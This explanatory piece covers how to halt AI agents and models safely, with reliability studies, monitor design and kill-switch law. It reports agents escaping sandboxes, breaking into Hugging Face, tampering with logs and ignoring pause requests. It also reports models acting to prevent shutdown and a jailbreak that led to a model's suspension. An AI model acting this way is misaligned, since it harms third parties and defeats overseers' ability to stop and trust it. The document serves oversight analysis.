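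*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested agents built on seven models, with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Some agents correctly calculated an average profit as asked, then repeated the calculation until they ran out of turns. When told to delete a patient's record "just for fun", some refused in words but then read the database and wrote code to remove the record. The study had only four tasks and used older models such as GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how common these failures are today.

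A simple program can catch the repetition by counting identical requests. Yu and colleagues treat three in a row as a sign of trouble. They also propose comparing an agent's stated intention with its requests. On their own logs, these checks caught the failures and raised no false alarms. But the only legitimate task was the profit calculation, so the result gives little evidence of how often the checks would interrupt ordinary jobs.

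Neither check would catch an action that looks reasonable but has one wrong detail. In simulated customer service for an airline, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. A refund limit can block a mistaken refund of $5,000, but it would miss one of $50 because the amount is normal.

An agent's confidence is not a dependable warning of failure either. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. Recent models are better *calibrated*, which means that jobs they rate at 80% succeed closer to 80% of the time. But to decide which job to stop, the harness needs *discrimination*, meaning that failures get lower ratings than successes. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and rates every job at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which jobs failed. Discrimination has improved in the customer-service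 tests but not in tests of general assistant work, where some of the newest models did worse.

Another program or a person therefore has to check the agent's requests, preferably before the harness carries them out. How sensitive this check should be depends on how well the system stops. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the others. It raises about two true alarms and ten false ones. If every alarm causes a blind stop, and h, the chance that a stop ends badly, is 15%, the false alarms cause about 1.5 bad endings and the true ones prevent about 1.6, so the monitor barely prevents more harm than it causes. With a rollback that cuts h to 0.15%, the false alarms cause only about 0.015 bad endings, which makes a sensitive monitor practical.

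### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests measured how well the company's models could exploit security flaws. The agents ran in *sandboxes* (isolated virtual computers) with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They escaped and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test tasks.

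OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. Staff revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed.
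- **8 July:** Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19–20 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. It connected this with the intrusion, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July, and stopped the tests.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family responsible. It later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

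OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the June alert and 12 days after the agents regained internet access. Redwood Research and METR, two research organisations that study AI risks, investigated the incident. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack.

Coverage counts only failures that lead to a move to the safe state, so the June alert is a miss even though the monitor worked and staff correctly traced the alert's cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several such warnings. At Salem, too, the plant computer had recorded the first failed trip before the second.

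OpenAI would have lost some research time by stopping the tests in June, but probably nobody would have been hurt. Because h was so close to zero, even a weak suspicion justified stopping them. A company using the same agents to run a customer's systems would have had more reason to hesitate.

The later stop ended the agents' activity but did not reverse its effects. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 repositories that carried their messages. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, and neither company could undo the agents' access to private data. Material left by a stopped agent can also help other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

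The tests also gave the agents little reason to stop on their own. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains models to report an impossible task, ask for clarification or stop safely. This should help, though a model that earns credit for stopping may give up on tasks it could have solved.

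Much of this account comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June or the shutdown after 19 July, the two parts that matter most for judging how well OpenAI could stop its agents.

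### Half an hour to check an alarm

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That claim calls for caution because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour with hindsight. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that, according to research at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, a chain of thought does not always reflect what drives a model's actions.

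Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Now it should stop unless somebody shows that it can continue, which is the same rule that the safer version of Rushby's shutdown program follows.

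But an agent can take many actions in an hour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of nearly 300 an hour. Any harmful actions before the monitor first detects the activity are additional.

The procedure also depends on staff responding when they are paged. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to halt tests across the company and to end a test if nobody responds. Until those tools work, the agents keep running when a page goes unanswered, so the procedure is not fail-safe.

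For tests like these, it would be safer to pause the run automatically and use the half hour to decide whether to restart it. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay. Checking before stopping makes more sense when a stop could do damage, as in the middle of the record move. Even then, the harness could immediately block payments and deletions while someone checks.

### Where the stop has to be

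A person can ask an agent to stop by sending a message to the model. This works if the model responds as intended, but it may not if the agent has gone wrong. Organisations including Palisade Research have published tests in which some models acted to prevent their own shutdown.

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it had received authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest, and one agent complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

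A dependable stop therefore has to work whatever text the model produces. It can act in three places:

1. **The harness** can refuse to carry out further requests. This is the quickest method, but it does not reach programs that the agent has already started elsewhere.
2. **Credentials**, such as passwords and access keys, let the agent use other systems. Revoking them blocks those programs too, if staff know about every credential the agent holds.
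3. **The network** can block traffic between the agent's computers and everything else. This also covers unknown credentials, as long as the agent has no foothold outside the blocked area.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted program. Its limits should be permissions and checks "that the agent cannot waive". Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, so the records that monitors use need the same protection.

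These controls must not share a weak point. OpenAI's sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but many of them used the same software service and credential. Agents used that service to exchange messages and to get out of the sandboxes. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to a cluster that supported the sandboxes, and a stop button may not work if it runs on a computer that the agent controls.

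Giving each agent its own credentials also lets staff revoke one agent's access without cutting off other programs. But revoking a credential between steps 21 and 26 of the record move is still a blind stop. The recovery software needs its own credentials so it can complete or reverse the switch after the agent loses access.

OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. No outsider appears to have confirmed this figure. It also combines the effects of the harness and the instructions, and the instructions work only if the model follows them.

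### What the reliability figures can support

If an agent had no safe state, it would have to keep working correctly for as long as people depended on it. Published measurements are far from showing that agents can do this.

METR's *time horizon* measures the length of task an AI agent can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Horizons have lengthened quickly with new models, but an agent still fails, by definition, one in five tasks at its 80% horizon.

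Shorter tasks are easier, but shortening them probably won't make failure rates very low. METR assumes that dividing task length by a given number always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. For a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of four, making tasks five times shorter would raise the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If that pattern continued, the model would reach one failure in a million only on tasks that take a person less than a hundredth of a second. This extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, since no test measures success on tasks that short, but it shows how far an 80% success rate is from the rates that aircraft need.

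Rabanser and colleagues measured other aspects of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. For each task they calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is about whether the agent behaves the same way each time.

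Even the newest models were only modestly consistent. Overall reliability improved slightly over two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in the general tasks. Agents handled injected faults such as failed connections well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. The newest models broke fewer safety rules, and serious violations were rare.

"Rare" has a limited meaning here because each model had only 130 runs, five on each of the 26 customer-service tasks. By the statistics in the section on aircraft, a model with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still have a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers also used another AI model to judge violations, and they acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

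Running several agents and taking a majority vote would not close the gap. If three agents each succeed 80% of the time and fail independently, the vote still fails about 10% of the time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the real improvement would be smaller than if they failed independently.

### Why the usual measures do not fit

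Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why the engineering definition of reliability, which refers to a required function and stated conditions, does not apply directly to agents.

**Failure is harder to define for an agent than for a reactor trip.** A trip fails if it does not insert enough rods. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. If an airline's agent changes the right booking without checking the caller's identity, it has completed the task but has not done so safely.

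An engineer needs to know what a system will have to do, and how often, to calculate its failure rate. An AI agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so a failure rate measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

An agent may respond differently to the same input, and the software, data and users around it keep changing, so a test result from March may no longer apply in June.

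Rabanser and colleagues present their measurements as a first step until the field has better definitions. Pan and colleagues are more confident that established methods can work now, if engineers state what counts as a failure, the conditions of use and the evidence together. They add that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so engineers have to repeat the affected tests after changing the model, its instructions or its tools.

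The two positions are compatible if the job is narrow enough. In moving its records, the shop can define failure as any missing, duplicated or contradictory record, and it can rehearse the move on copies of its database with the same model and tools. If 3,000 realistic rehearsals produced no failure, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. This would be useful evidence for a job that can be rolled back, but it would not apply to the same agent booking flights.

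Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands over to a person. This is sensible when the system is answering questions, but when it is controlling a process, it is sensible only if the person can take over before the process becomes dangerous.

### A halt "in a safe state"

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have a safe way to stop. These include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws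 already cover.

The article does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it means for each system. A button that only ends the process would be enough for an agent that ranks job applications for a person to review. If the agent also sends rejections, the stop procedure has to cover applicants who have already received one by mistake.

An agent that controls a process continuously can halt safely only if something else takes over. Yu and colleagues point to an established design, the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. In a heating plant, for example, an agent could adjust the burners to save fuel while a conventional controller monitored the temperature and pressure. Pressing the stop button would transfer control to the conventional controller, which would also take over automatically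 if a reading approached its limit. The agent could then fail fairly often without endangering anyone, as long as the limits left the conventional controller enough time to act.

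## AI services: shutting down a model that others rely on

The operator of a heating plant can check that the conventional controller works before stopping the agent. A company that sells access to an AI model has no such check, because its customers do the work that depends on the model. It can switch the model off without knowing which customers have a backup.

### How a harmless stop becomes harmful

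A company can withdraw a model on the day it launches without disrupting customers, because nobody depends on it yet. Over the following months, some customers build the model into their work and stop maintaining their old methods. A bank may retire the rules it used to sort suspicious payments. A software supplier may put the model inside a product that hundreds of hospitals use, some of them without knowing it is there. As this happens, h, the chance that stopping the model does harm, rises even if the model has not changed.

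Suppose a hospital sends family doctors 1,000 letters a day about changes in their patients' treatment. Twenty clerks used to type 50 each. Two years after the hospital adopted a model to write the letters, only four clerks remain. Finding and training 16 temporary clerks would take ten days. The table shows what happens if the company that provides the model withdraws it for 18 days.

| What the hospital has | Letters sent per day | Letters waiting after 18 days |
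|---|---|---|
| All 20 clerks, as at launch | 1,000 | 0 |
| Four clerks and no warning | 200 for ten days, then 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Four clerks and ten days' notice | 1,000 | 0 |
| Four clerks, with the model at half speed for the first ten days | 700 for ten days, then 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Four clerks and a substitute model that can write nine letters in ten | 1,000 | 0 |

Some of the 8,000 letters will concern a changed dose or a drug the patient should no longer take. The hospital will also need another 16 days to catch up after the model restarts, if the model can write 1,500 letters a day.

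Notice and a staged reduction require the suspect model to keep running for ten more days, so they suit a weak suspicion or a slow problem. If the model is doing serious damage, the company has to stop it at once, and the hospital can then rely only on a substitute or on people who can still do the work.

A substitute has to be ready beforehand. Pan and colleagues point out that test evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so the hospital must try its letters on the second model too. The second model also needs spare capacity. Suppose two companies each handle 100 requests a second and could handle 130. If one stops and all its customers move to the other, the remaining company receives 200 requests a second and has to turn away 35% of them. As with the robotaxis in San Francisco, a stop may do harm when it happens to everyone, even if one customer alone could easily cope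 with it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on the Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein, reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable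 way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

One user, Willison (2026), recorded the shutdown with a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program received a normal reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that was still available, as were the company's other models. Users therefore had a substitute, but Willison's program requested Fable 5 by name, so it failed instead of switching automatically.

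Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending the model.

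On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) therefore gives the length of the suspension as 19 days.

The restored service included a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had trained it to block the reported technique, which it did more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat weaker one. This lets Anthropic use sensitive classifiers, for the same reason that Airbus can use sensitive monitoring while spare computers remain.

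Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But people can have access to a model without depending on it. Someone who started using Fable 5 on Tuesday could usually go back on Friday night to whatever they had used on Monday. Two years later, the same order might have cut off users who did depend on the model, such as the hospital with its four clerks.

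The best argument for the government's decision is that stopping a model in its first week does so little harm that fairly weak evidence can justify it. This argument is stronger for a short suspension than for a long one. Government testers could check Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things in a matter of days, and the longer the suspension lasted, the stronger the justification it needed.

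Rozenshtein criticizes the United States for having enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that holding every company to the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new models, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

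### Pausing a model that has no customers

OpenAI's pauses later that summer affected far fewer outsiders. In August 2026, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September it paused training again after finding more unauthorised activity by its agents, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October.

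An unfinished model has no customers, and engineers can normally restart a training run from a saved copy. OpenAI had to pay for idle computers, accept a delay and risk losing ground to competitors. People waiting for the new model were disappointed, but they had not yet replaced any clerks with it. A developer that finds a problem before release can therefore stop with very little risk to anyone else, although it may have strong commercial reasons not to.

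### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. They want to replace improvised orders like the one in June with a power made for the purpose. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

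Lieu's published text, dated 13 July, applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It covers companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Updates may be necessary because, on a narrow reading, the revenue test exempts a model in the calendar year of its launch, when stopping it is least disruptive.

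The bill would require each covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures. The bill lists these measures without defining them, so the table describes them according to ordinary usage.

| Measure | What it means | Effect on the hospital |
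|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The model keeps running, but with fewer requests, fewer users or less computing power | Letters take longer, and staff can send the urgent ones first |
| Disable a capability | The model loses one function, such as running code | None, if the letters do not need that function |
| Suspend | Access stops but is expected to return | The hospital needs a temporary substitute |
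| Shut down | The system stops running altogether | The hospital may need a permanent replacement |

The power to order any of this would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

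- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had its first formal answer within about a week.

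The Secretary probably could not have issued the June order under this bill, though. Researchers had asked Fable 5 to find software flaws, and it had found some. Nobody had died, and no one has claimed that the model hid anything or resisted a shutdown. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Fable 5 case, but the emergency power is better suited to agents that act on their own than to a model that does what a user asks.

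The bill also has much firmer requirements for being able to stop a model than for protecting the people who rely on it. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and graduated measures, including moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the bill does not oblige a hospital or its software supplier to have a backup. After an order, the company must notify users "to the extent practicable", so the notice may arrive after the service has stopped. A hospital that gets the model through a supplier may not be on the company's list of users.

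Customers can prepare without waiting for a law. Gartner's *First Take* on the bill advises them to design their systems so that business processes keep running if a vendor is forced offline. Switching to Opus 4.8 would not have met that standard, because an order against all of Anthropic's models would have removed it too.

### California's order and what followed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. News coverage associated it with a kill switch, but according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order did not require companies to install one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

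The recommendations go further than the order did. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use this power when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The experts also want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The federal bill would allow 15 days.

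California's officials could act on an imminent danger, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. Acting earlier can prevent the first disaster, but it will also cause more unnecessary shutdowns. California would therefore have more need than the federal government to know who depends on a model before ordering a shutdown.

Both powers were still proposals at the start of December 2026. H.R. 9917 had not become law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed within 30 days, before he left office. California's legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December.

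### Is there a plug to pull?

A widely used model runs as many copies in many data centres. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so there was no single switch to turn it off. Anthropic still cut off access within hours, which shows that a company can do this when it controls how customers reach the model and nothing resists the shutdown.

That is weak evidence about an emergency in which agents have started programs on other people's computers. In *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of California's experts, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions. A legal order helps against a developer that refuses to act. If the developer has lost control, the state also needs help from cloud companies and network operators, arranged beforehand.

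The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* treats such emergencies as science fiction. Its example is an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. But in July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to part of their own testing system, so the example better supports keeping the switch out of the system's reach than having no switch.

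Open-weight models are harder to shut down because a developer cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. If those tests were sound, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep the disputed ability from attackers.

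Defenders of a switch can reply that the most capable models mostly come from companies that keep their weights private, so a switch covers those models as long as open ones are less capable. Any control over open models has to come before publication, because the developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded.

The shutdown switch is itself a target. A criminal could seize control of it and demand a ransom from the company, and a hostile state could use it to disrupt hospitals and banks at a chosen moment. A government could also threaten to use it to win an unrelated dispute. Requiring two approvals out of three, like a reactor trip, would prevent someone with one stolen key from stopping the service, while still allowing a shutdown when one official is absent.

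A blunt shutdown also interrupts work that has nothing to do with the danger. The June order targeted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. An order can be only as narrow as the controls the company has already built. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5, which probably helped the government let some of them return four days before its own controls ended, even though that version had fewer safeguards. The federal bill would make narrow orders more practical by requiring companies to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use.

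### Building the means to halt in advance

If ordinary shutdown fails everywhere, the remaining options are drastic. In November 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined several ways to fight an AI system that had escaped control worldwide. They included shutting down the global internet and setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. These measures would also disable hospitals, water supplies and communications, and might not stop the system.

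Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argue for preparing much earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they propose that countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to jointly restrict dangerous AI development and deployment. They call this an "off switch" and expect that the world will need to use it to halt the most advanced AI work.

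People can want the switch without sharing that expectation or believing that a halt will ever be necessary, because governments cannot write laws, negotiate inspections and locate the relevant computers in the few days an emergency might allow.

The main objection to an international system able to stop AI work is that it would need extensive monitoring and would give great power to whoever ran it. Rival states may refuse to join, or join and cheat. Governments able to stop AI work might also be tempted to do so on poor evidence. These are good reasons to limit the system and allow appeals, but a government without a prepared procedure may also act on poor evidence, and with cruder tools, as the use of export law in June suggests.

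The harm from using such a switch depends on what it stops. Halting the training of new models leaves existing services running, so the hospital's letters still go out. Halting models already in use stops the letters too, and does more damage as more organisations give up their alternatives. The hospital can limit this damage by switching its own model off for one day every few months and having the substitute and the remaining clerks take over. If they cannot cope, it can switch the model back on the same afternoon and fix the problem before a shutdown it does not control.
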